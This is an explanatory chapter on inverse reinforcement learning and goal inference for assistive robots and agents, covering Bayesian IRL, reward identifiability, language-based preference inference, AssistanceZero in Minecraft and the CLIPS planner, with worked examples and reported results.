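A robot that has recognized lemonade as the goal still doesn't know whether the cook would accept limes, or would rather go without than use up the last lemon. When the same cook bakes a cake the next day, the robot has to infer the new goal from scratch. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to use the same behaviour to learn a reward function that scores every outcome the cook might care about and still applies when the task changes. IRL assumes that the cook's behaviour is good and looks for the reward function, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given and the robot looks for good behaviour.

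### The case for inferring what the user values

People balance several things they care about without being able to say how. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed a way to learn from an expert's demonstrations in such cases. A good driver, for example, trades speed against comfort and distance from other cars, but Abbeel and Ng point out that the exact trade-off may be hard to write down. A goal such as "reach the airport" doesn't specify the trade-off, but an observer can estimate it from how the person drives.

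A reward function also applies in situations where the robot has never watched the user. If a robot has only copied a cook's habit of taking lemons from the fridge, the habit is useless when there are none. A robot that knows how the cook values sourness, cost and waiting time can work out whether to use limes or order more lemons. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue on these grounds that the reward function is usually the most compact description of a task and the one that transfers best.

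Many kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence of a person's reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists demonstrations, comparisons between two options, spoken instructions, a push that moves a robot's arm aside, and the decision to switch the robot off. A robot can even learn something about people's preferences from a neat row of shoes by the door, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

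### Ng and Russell's formulation

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem in the form that later work builds on. The observer knows the possible states, the actions, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It has seen the user's policy, or samples of behaviour that follow it, and assumes that the policy is optimal. From this it must infer R, a list with one reward for every state.

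To test a candidate R, the observer first calculates how much discounted reward the user would collect from each state by following the observed policy:

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under that policy, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The observer then checks whether the user could have done better by choosing differently. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the user does next, so only the following states matter. The candidate passes if, for every action a,

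(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0

where P_a holds the probabilities when the user takes action a. In words, the observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Suppose a cook can make either lemonade or fish and then enjoys the result indefinitely, with γ = 0.9. A reward of r at every step is worth 10r in total. If the cook makes lemonade, the test requires only that 10 times the reward for lemonade is at least 10 times the reward for fish. Rewards of 1 for lemonade and 0 for fish pass, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0.

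Ng and Russell call this surplus of solutions degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards that sets the reward to zero in most states. Standard linear programming software can find this function because every condition is linear in the rewards. However, the method returns a single reward function without estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and a robot needs that estimate to decide whether to fetch a jug.

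### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir replace the single answer with a probability for every reward function. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a prior over reward functions. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely. If the user is probably pursuing a goal, a better choice is a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.
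2. Calculate how likely each observed action is under each reward function. For this they use the Boltzmann formula, so a user who sometimes errs no longer breaks the method.
3. Combine the prior with the likelihoods of all the observed actions by Bayes' rule.
4. Act on the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The third step needs an approximation because there are too many reward functions to check one by one. The algorithm takes a random walk among them. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current rewards and decides whether to accept it by comparing the posterior probabilities before and after. In the long run, it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Comparing two candidates normally means solving a planning problem for each, so the algorithm saves time by keeping the last optimal policy and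 revising it only when the new rewards make some other action better.

The fourth step relies on a proof that the best policy for the average reward function also has the smallest expected loss across the possible reward functions. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. The proof assumes that learning is finished, so the rule, like the shortcut Fern and colleagues used, never leads the robot to ask a question.

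Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's in simulated environments with between 10 and 1,000 states. They observed two imperfect agents, one that had stopped learning before it found the optimal policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and produced better policies. This shows that the method tolerates some kinds of error, but both agents were programs, so the test doesn't show that it tolerates human error. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the observer has seen a complete and optimal policy, Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward function under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero, which means its heuristic against degenerate solutions amounts to assuming that prior.

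### A request as a choice among alternatives

Bayesian IRL needs a value for each thing the user does, and words are the difficult case. Jeon and colleagues solve this by treating all feedback as a choice, which requires two ingredients. The first is a choice set C, containing everything the user could have done instead. The second is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it would bring about. The probability that the user picks option c is then

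P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r scores the robot's behaviour and the sum runs over the options c′ in C. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

When a user presses a robot's off button, for example, the robot stops where it is. If the user had done nothing, it would have carried on. The robot can therefore infer that the user prefers that it stop rather than do what it was about to do, and it can avoid similar actions in future.

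The same reasoning applies to words. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a user who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can draw this conclusion only because the formula compares the utterance with others the user might have chosen. Jeon and colleagues show that, for language, their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model in linguistics of how listeners infer what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

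For "Are there any lemons?", the robot's designer has to supply both the choice set and the grounding. The choice set must include the other things the cook could have done, such as asking about limes, asking for lemonade outright or opening the fridge. Leaving one out distorts the inference, a risk Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody observes the set directly. The grounding is even harder to supply. Taken literally, the question leads to an answer, which is about equally useful for making lemonade and for cooking fish. To learn anything about the reward, the robot must ground the question in what would follow the answer, such as lemons on the counter and then a jug on the table. Plan recognition makes these connections through preconditions and effects, and the formula still needs them.

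The formula makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence. If each piece depends only on the reward, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, and it can use a separate β for each kind. For example, it might trust what a cook does with the ingredients more than an offhand remark. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The user's choice between kinds of feedback is also informative, because a user who switches the robot off has also decided not to correct it.

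### What a request for JetBlue reveals

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a user who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The assistant can book that flight from the request alone, but to book the next one unaided, it has to infer why the user wanted this one.

Suppose that JetBlue costs $300 and the only alternative, United, costs $200. The assistant assigns equal prior probability to two reward functions and uses β = 1. Under the first, flying with JetBlue adds 2 to the reward and every $100 of the fare subtracts 1. Under the second, only the fare matters, and every $100 still subtracts 1.

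Under the first reward function, JetBlue scores 2 − 3 = −1 and United scores −2. JetBlue is ahead by 1, so the user asks for it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Under the second, JetBlue is behind by 1, and the probability is 0.27. Bayes' rule gives the two reward functions posteriors of 0.73 and 0.27.

Now swap the prices, so that JetBlue costs $200 and United $300. The user makes the same request in the same words.

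| Offer | Likelihood if the airline matters | Likelihood if only price matters | Posterior: airline matters | Posterior: only price matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue $300, United $200 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| JetBlue $200, United $300 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A user who likes JetBlue is more likely to make the second request than the first, but the second is much weaker evidence of that preference because a user who wants the cheapest flight would usually make it too. The first request means paying $100 extra. An assistant that maximizes average reward under its current beliefs would pay up to $100 more for JetBlue before any request. The first request raises that limit to $146, while the second raises it only to $113.

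The calculation uses only which flight the user chose. Lin and colleagues add that the wording is evidence too, since the user said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the $300 flight". Their model of the user has two parts:

P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the utterance and θ represents the user's preferences. P_action is high for utterances that would lead the assistant to book the best available flight. P_reward is high for utterances that describe the user's preferences, regardless of which flights are available. The parameter α sets how much weight the user gives to the present booking relative to later ones.

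To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers as user and assistant. The user received a secret list of weights, from −1 to 1, on eight features such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of six rounds, the pair saw three new flights. After the user described the best one in the first round, the assistant could guess the user's favourite or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong guesses and earned the most for correct guesses made without asking, so users had a reason to reveal their general preferences. The pairs produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some users were specific ("i like the flight that is $64"), some described their tastes at length, and many did some of both ("one stop that is short").

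The model then estimated the weights from the utterances in the 91 highest-scoring games. Lin and colleagues measured how often those estimates picked the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three. For comparison, they calculated the score of a system given the exact values of some of the eight weights and no information about the others.

| Source of the estimate | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% |
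| One weight known exactly | 43.0% |
| Two weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| The chosen flight only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| The wording only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Three weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The first method, which corresponds to ordinary IRL and learns only from the user's choices, did worst of the three. Most of the improvement came from the user's words. Choices became more useful as the games went on, because users kept mentioning the same one or two strong preferences, while each new choice gave some information about all eight features. Picking the better of the two single-source methods in each round, which requires knowing the answer, would have reached 62.9%. It is still difficult to tell whether a user is stating a preference or just identifying a flight, and "I like the cheap jetblue flight" may be either.

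The test favours the method in some ways. The researchers assigned the preferences, users had an incentive to explain them, and the evaluation used the pairs who had communicated best. Even so, the model inferred about as much information as a user would give by stating three of the eight preferences.

### Why behaviour does not fix a unique reward function

The JetBlue calculation compared two reward functions. Many others would have predicted the same request equally well, and more data would not always distinguish between them.

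The simplest case is a constant reward, where every outcome is worth the same to the user. Every action is then optimal, so under Ng and Russell's test a constant reward explains any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that further observations can never exclude it. The Boltzmann assumption helps here because it predicts that an indifferent user chooses at random. If a user asks for the more expensive JetBlue flight all ten times, those requests are about 45 times more likely under the first reward function in the example than under indifference. But the assumption doesn't help detect a constant added to the reward of every option. If every flight is worth an extra 5 to the user, the choice probabilities stay the same.

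The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A user who cares a lot but chooses carelessly therefore behaves the same as one who cares half as much but chooses twice as precisely. Separating a user's mistakes from their preferences requires an assumption from outside the data.

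Tasks with several steps have a further ambiguity, known as potential shaping. Suppose the cook takes lemons out of the fridge and later squeezes them. The cook may value only the lemonade, or may also gain 1 unit of reward when the lemons reach the counter and lose 1 unit when they leave it. The gain and the loss cancel in every plan, so (leaving discounting aside) the cook behaves the same way in both cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity remains even after unlimited observations of a Boltzmann-rational user with known β. One other ambiguity remains when an action can have several outcomes, because behaviour reveals the average reward of those outcomes but not how the reward is divided among them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends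 results of this kind to environments with continuous states and actions.

### How much the ambiguity matters

One reply is to rely on priors. Most people prefer cheaper flights, other things being equal, and a robot that starts from this belief needs less evidence. A sensible prior also makes absurd reward functions unlikely. But if two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, the data never change their relative probabilities, which stay as the designer set them in the prior.

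Watching a user choose from different sets of options gives evidence about the reward. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y. The observer can test this by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y has some value, and the observer can roughly estimate it from the distances. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. An observer who could redesign the environment freely would need only a few experiments, and the number would grow with the logarithm of the number of states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can reveal the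 reward up to a constant, if the user's choices are noisy in a known way.

A household robot can't move the walls, but some environments change on their own. Airlines change their prices every day, and a user who pays $100 extra for JetBlue but refuses to pay $300 extra has shown that the airline is worth between $100 and $300 more to them. Such variation probably helps more than collecting many kinds of feedback in one environment. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining them removes little of the ambiguity.

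The most persuasive reply is that the robot only needs a reward function that leads to the right decisions, even if it isn't the true one. Whether the cook enjoys having lemons on the counter doesn't matter if the robot's plans would be the same either way. Abbeel and Ng proved a similar result for their algorithm. The policy it learns performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even if the algorithm never recovers that function.

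This reply is safe as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Suppose a cook regularly reaches without looking into a bowl that holds equal numbers of lemons and limes. The behaviour is the same whether a lemon is worth 2 and a lime nothing, or each is worth 1. In another kitchen, where the bowl holds only limes, reaching in is worth nothing under the first reward function and 1 under the second, so the robot can't tell whether it should bother. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, and the probabilities of the outcomes change, the learned reward for the affected actions could be anything. Transfer to new settings was one of the main reasons for inferring rewards, and it is where the guarantee is weakest. In practice the damage depends on how much the new setting differs, and on whether the designer has limited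 the reward to features, such as price and airline, that mean the same everywhere.

### Assumptions about the user

The methods in this section depend on a common set of assumptions about the person they observe:

- The user wants the same things throughout, as in the original assistance game.
- The user tries to maximize reward, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Someone who is trying out flavours to see what they like violates this, as Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge.
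- The user's choice depends only on the present situation. In reality, a user who said "JetBlue" this morning may leave it out this afternoon because the assistant has already heard it.
- The robot knows which options the user was considering. If United never appeared on the user's screen, asking for JetBlue at $300 reveals nothing about the airline.
- The user knows how the environment works and what state it is in.
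- The features in the reward function cover what the user cares about. An assistant that tracks only price and airline will attribute a choice made for the legroom to one of those two.

Lin and colleagues relax the usual further assumption that users think only of the current task, by allowing them to describe their preferences for later use. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

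### AssistanceZero: choosing a user model for a large game

The Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues are the best recent evidence that an assistant can play a large assistance game, and they test one of these assumptions. The hidden parameter θ is the complete blueprint of a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, so the reward function scores progress toward a single goal. The experiments test whether an assistant can cope with an enormous number of possible goals, but they don't cover trade-offs such as price against airline.

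Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint places most of its early blocks wrongly, loses points, and learns to build nothing. Its rewards are also noisy because they depend on what the user is doing. Even after much tuning, the best PPO assistant built only about 7% of the house.

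AssistanceZero separates inferring the user's goal from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes the history of the game and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of the remaining reward, the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the user's next action. The search uses the last two to simulate what would happen after each possible move. By training on many houses, the network learns to predict the blueprint from what the user has done so far. This prediction serves the same purpose as a posterior, although AssistanceZero never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. With the same simulated user, this assistant built 27% of the house.

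The assistant has to train with a simulated user, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models. Two were pure reward maximizers, one of which approximated a Boltzmann-rational user. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table compares one model of each kind with real participants building alone.

| Builder | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
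|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational model | 96% | 100% |
| Imitation | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real participants | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing user models built far faster than people and were by far the worst at predicting what people would do next. Assistants trained with them also performed worst when paired with the other user models. This is direct evidence against the standard user model of IRL, at least in a task with more than 20,000 possible actions, too many for a person to weigh. The best assistants were trained with user models that combined imitation with planning.

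Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two assistants whose training was modelled on that of language models. The first learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second received further training on recordings of a skilled human assistant. A simulated user who needed 245 actions alone needed 240 with the first, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. The second assistant had few recordings to learn from, since a human assistant had taken part in only half of the 18 sessions, and more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

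Sixteen people took part in the final study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the assistant trained on human recordings, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. Only the participants could see the blueprint. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on recordings and 4.0 for the human expert. Its response to correction impressed them most. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it inferred that similar blocks were also wrong and removed them.

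## Inferring a joint plan from words and actions

The Minecraft assistant inferred the blueprint just from what its users built, while the flight-booking model had only its users' descriptions. A cook usually gives both kinds of evidence at once, for example by taking three glasses from the cupboard and saying, "Could you get the lemons?" The glasses could be for wine and the lemons for fish, but together they suggest lemonade for three.

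Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that combines evidence from the user's words and actions. Their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), does plan recognition within an assistance game. Like Ramírez and Geffner's method, CLIPS runs a planner for each goal on a list, but it plans for the user and the robot together, so a request can count as evidence of what the user expects the robot to do.

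### One plan for two

CLIPS fixes a user model, which turns the game into a POMDP. The model relies on joint intentionality, the idea from psychology that people cooperate by treating a goal as shared and each thinking about what both should do. A cook who plans this way works out a good plan for the pair, carries out one part and expects the robot to do the other, without having to predict how the robot will interpret the cook's intentions. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) gives the example "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", which describes both the speaker's part of the plan and the robot's. From this request, CLIPS can infer that the shared goal is pizza.

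The model describes the user's behaviour in five steps:

1. The user has one goal, g, from a fixed list. CLIPS gives every goal the same prior probability.
2. The user works out a joint policy, π, which gives the probability of each pair of actions, one for the user and one for the robot. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to pairs, so a pair is more likely if it leaves a cheaper route to the goal.
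3. The user takes an action from this policy and assumes that the robot will act on it too.
4. The user may also speak, and the words describe part of the policy.
5. The actions change the state, and the user continues from there.

The designer can leave β uncertain. CLIPS assigns probabilities to 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and updates the probabilities after every action, so it infers less from the movements of a user who wanders about. In the gridworld tests, it also considered four sets of action costs, to allow for users who want to do more or less of the work themselves. Each hypothesis in those tests combines a goal with a set of costs, which is slightly closer to a reward function than a goal alone.

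### From the plan to a sentence

To calculate how likely a request is under a given plan, CLIPS models how the user might have produced it. It runs the plan forward and lists the actions that the user and the robot would take. It keeps only the salient actions, the kinds that people tend to mention. In the gridworld, these are picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door, but not walking from one square to the next. It then randomly selects up to three of these actions in the gridworld, or up to four in the household tests, because long requests take effort. The result is a formal command, such as one for the robot to hand the user a blue key.

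A language model supplies the last step. Its prompt contains 12 or 18 examples that pair a command with a sentence, such as "Can you unlock the door for me?" From these, it gives the probability that someone who meant the command would have used the user's exact words. Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π)

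Here u is the utterance, s is the state, and the sum runs over the commands c that the plan allows. The language model is used only to compare the utterance with commands, and the planner connects those commands to goals. That connection provides the grounding that Jeon and colleagues' formula requires, because the plan specifies what would happen if the robot did as the user asked.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, which had learned only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions can make a model overconfident about a single wording, but Bayes' rule requires sensible probabilities for the other possible wordings too.

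Unlike a speaker in rational speech act theory, the user in this model mentions useful steps without looking for the words that would best distinguish one goal from another.

### From the sentence back to the goal

The robot sees the user's actions and hears the words, and has to work back to the goal and the plan. The posterior is

P(g, π | a^H, u, do(a^R)) ∝ P(g, π) · Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) · P(aₜ^H | sₜ, π)

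The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the product runs over the time steps t. At each step, CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to update on what the user did and said, treating silence as evidence too. The full formula also includes the probability of each new state, which cancels out because it is the same under every hypothesis.

CLIPS searches outwards from the current state and reuses the results of earlier searches, because calculating the policies in advance for every possible state would take too long. This concentrates the computation on situations close to what has actually happened.

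### Why the robot's own actions are not evidence

The formula correctly omits the probability of the robot's actions, a^R, although the joint policy provides it. Including it would make the robot treat its own actions as evidence of the user's plan. Suppose the user is either making lemonade or writing a shopping list, with equal probability. In the lemonade plan the robot has things to fetch, so it would wait at any given step with probability 0.1. In the shopping-list plan it has nothing to do and would wait with probability 0.9. The robot is unsure, so it waits. If it counted this waiting as evidence, the probability of the shopping list would rise to 0.9 after one step and 0.999 after three, and the robot would conclude that the user didn't need its help purely because it had not helped.

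The robot waited because it was unsure, and it would have waited whichever goal was the true one, so it is a mistake to treat its action as if the user's plan had produced it. In causal theory, an action imposed from outside a model is called an intervention, written here as do(a^R). When the robot's action is modeled this way, the inferred goal no longer has to account for it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the same mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A program has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The program lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns a probability of one to having found the prize, when the correct probability is one half. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based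 on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already argued that an agent should not draw inferences from its own actions.

The robot can still learn from what happens next. If it brings a jug and the cook puts it back, the cook's response is a user action and counts fully as evidence. An outside observer can treat both parties' actions as evidence if both are following the same plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation applied the observer's formula to the participants.

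### Acting on several plans at once

To choose an action, the robot calculates the expected cost of each one and takes the cheapest:

a^R = argmin Σ wᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a^H, a^R)

Here wᵢ is the posterior probability of hypothesis i, and Qᵢ is the estimated cost of reaching that hypothesis's goal if the robot takes this action now and both parties then follow the plan. This rule, known as Q_MDP, is the shortcut that Fern and colleagues used. It never gives the robot a reason to ask a question.

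The robot uses the user's words as evidence for inferring a plan, not as instructions to carry out. It then does whatever would make the likely plans easier to complete, which can be more than the user asked for.

### Asking for one key and needing two

The gridworld is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The user wants one of four coloured gems, which often lie behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems. In one problem, the user asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem.

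A simplified version with invented numbers shows how CLIPS can handle this. Suppose the red gem lies behind two red doors and the yellow gem behind one. The plan for the yellow gem requires one key, so the user can only ask for one. The plan for the red gem requires two, and we assume the user is equally likely to mention one or both. A request for one key then has a likelihood of 1 for the yellow gem and 0.5 for the red gem, so the words alone favour the yellow gem by 0.67 to 0.33.

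However, the user took two steps towards the doors in front of the red gem before speaking. Suppose each step had a probability of 0.8 under the plan for the red gem and 0.2 under the plan for the yellow gem.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the two steps | Likelihood of the request | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red gem | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Yellow gem | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 |

The robot should now fetch both keys, unless the second is far away. In the test, CLIPS fetched both, while assistants that followed the literal request did not.

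CLIPS can make this inference because its user model allows people to mention only part of a plan. The inference also depends on the assumed costs. In all four sets of costs, picking up a key costs the user five units and the robot one, so a good joint plan usually has the robot pick up the keys. A user who asked for one key because they meant to fetch the other themselves would get a key they didn't need.

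### One door for two gems

In another problem, the user asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem being the user's goal, though the green one is still possible.

The costs and probabilities in the next table are again invented. A gem that the user can no longer reach has a cost of 50.

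| Robot's action | Cost if the goal is blue (probability 0.6) | Cost if the goal is green (probability 0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock Door 2 | 8 | 50 | 24.8 |
| Unlock Door 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An assistant that committed to the most likely goal would open Door 2 to save two steps. With these costs, Door 2 would be the better choice only if the blue gem had a probability above 0.95. The expected-cost rule chooses Door 3, as CLIPS did in the test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with one that samples a goal from the posterior and follows the plan for that goal. The sampling rule opened Door 2 an average of 66% of the time.

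### Tests in a gridworld and a household

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 gridworld problems and 25 household problems. The household problems are set in a simulator called VirtualHome and have 6 or 12 possible goals. The user might be setting a table, preparing food or choosing drinks. The request for forks and knives after the user has put out three plates comes from one of these problems.

They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also tested literal assistants, which carried out the request without considering the goal and then stopped helping. For the gridworld, 100 people each watched 15 problems, selected the gems the user might want, and chose the keys or doors that would help. Correct answers earned a bonus, which was smaller for anyone who had selected several gems.

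The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS.

| Method | True goal, gridworld | Plan length, gridworld | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant (the more efficient version in the gridworld) | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
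| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

A perfect score was impossible because more than one goal remained possible in some problems. Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little in the gridworld. This is partly because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary in how much the words and the actions each revealed.

CLIPS was better at choosing how to help than at identifying the goal. In the gridworld, 97% of the keys and doors it chose were correct, and it found 97% of the correct ones, compared with 83% and 85% for the human raters. In the household problems, CLIPS found everything the user needed, but 13% of what it chose was unnecessary.

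CLIPS's answers were also close to the human raters' answers. Across the gridworld problems, they correlated with the average rater's answers at 0.93 for the goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. A typical individual rater's correlation with the average was lower, at 0.85 and 0.87. The version that used only words reached 0.74 and 0.83, and the version that used only actions reached just 0.15 and 0.45. There were no human raters for the household problems.

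### When the words matter most

In the main tests, the assistants stopped updating their probabilities once the user had finished speaking, because the human raters saw nothing after that point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version in which the assistants kept watching while they helped, and most of the disadvantage of using actions alone disappeared. The actions-only assistant's plans fell from 1.68 to 1.15 times the length of the original CLIPS plans in the gridworld, and from 1.30 to 1.03 times in the household.

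CLIPS itself improved slightly in the gridworld, to 0.99, but worsened to 1.12 in the household. In one household problem, the robot and the simulated user kept reacting to each other without making progress. The household difference between 1.03 and 1.12 is well within the margin of error. For an assistant that can keep watching, these tests therefore show a moderate benefit from the words in the gridworld and no clear benefit in the household.

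A predecessor of CLIPS shows the same pattern over time. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled an outside observer who watches a user and a robot in the same kind of gridworld. They showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom also saw the user's opening request. The table gives the average probability of the true goal at the beginning and at the observers' last judgment.

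| Observer | At the beginning | At the last judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with the request | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Model, without it | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| People, with the request | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| People, without it | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The request made a large difference at the beginning and almost none by the end. The beginning matters more for a kitchen robot, because there is much less left to fetch once the cook is squeezing lemons.

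Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that treating the pair as one mind with one plan is odd, because the user would have no reason to describe a plan the robot already shared. They defend the assumption as a useful simplification, since the observer then doesn't have to model what each party believes about the other.

### The GPT-4V comparison

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the gridworld problems to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images. It received the rules and one picture of the gridworld, with no worked examples. It gave the true goal an average probability of 0.29, barely better than guessing. Its explanations correctly linked keys to doors of the same colour, but it overlooked doors and named objects that weren't in the pictures.

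That result is now outdated. In *Theory of Mind in Action* by Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), the later model GPT-4o identified the user's goal in 85% of 20 problems based on the same gridworlds, compared with 80% for human participants. Its prompt described the layouts in text and included seven worked examples. With a simpler prompt, its accuracy was only 50%.

### How far the results carry over to real users

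In these tests, CLIPS helped only a simulated user, and the plan lengths come from those simulations. The simulated user followed a joint plan to the true goal whenever possible, which is close to what CLIPS assumes. To allow for a bad assistant, the user carried on alone if the robot's behaviour became ten times more likely under random choice than under the joint plan. But the user never forgot a key or had an unusual idea of how to share the work.

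One gridworld problem suggests how CLIPS could fail with less predictable people. The user moved inefficiently toward the true goal, so CLIPS inferred the wrong one, and the assistant using the expected-cost rule confidently took the wrong actions. The rule that picks a goal at random did better here because it sometimes picked the right one.

The agreement with the human raters shows that people who overhear a request interpret it much as CLIPS does. The raters' answers can't settle whether people who need help choose their words by selecting steps from a joint plan.

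The problems were also small. CLIPS checked every goal on a list of at most 12, and every command that the plan allowed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many more goals, plans and commands. They chose the salient actions by hand, as well as the formula for estimating the work remaining in a household plan. The user gave only one instruction in the gridworld, because a second would have made the goal obvious. That makes the test harder than many real conversations, in which a user can add a detail or correct a misunderstanding. Ten of the household problems included more than one instruction.

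CLIPS could treat "Are there any lemons?" as an indirect way of saying "Bring me the lemons", as long as the language model assigned the question some probability given that command. Even a very low probability would be enough, because only the differences between plans affect the posterior. But CLIPS has no command for sincerely asking whether there are lemons, and its user, like the agent in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, already knows what is in the fridge.

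A later system, *Assistron* (2026), did combine words and movements in a test with real users. Seventeen novices used speech and a joystick to make a robot arrange objects into an arrangement only they knew. The robot inferred their intended actions from both, which halved the time they spent actively controlling it compared with using the joystick alone. The study supports combining the two kinds of evidence, but it doesn't test whether users have a joint plan in mind.

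### A helper for hundreds of possible goals

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) addresses two of these weaknesses, the short list of goals and the lack of real users, but its helper infers goals from actions alone. The household tasks have 661 possible goals, such as putting three plates and three forks on the coffee table.

A neural network proposes 20 goals, some of which may be the same, based on how the home has changed so far. For each goal, a planner predicts what the user will do next. The helper discards a goal when the user does something that isn't in its predicted plan. If no goals are left, or if 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more. This test is cruder than the one in CLIPS because a single unexpected action eliminates a goal instead of lowering its probability.

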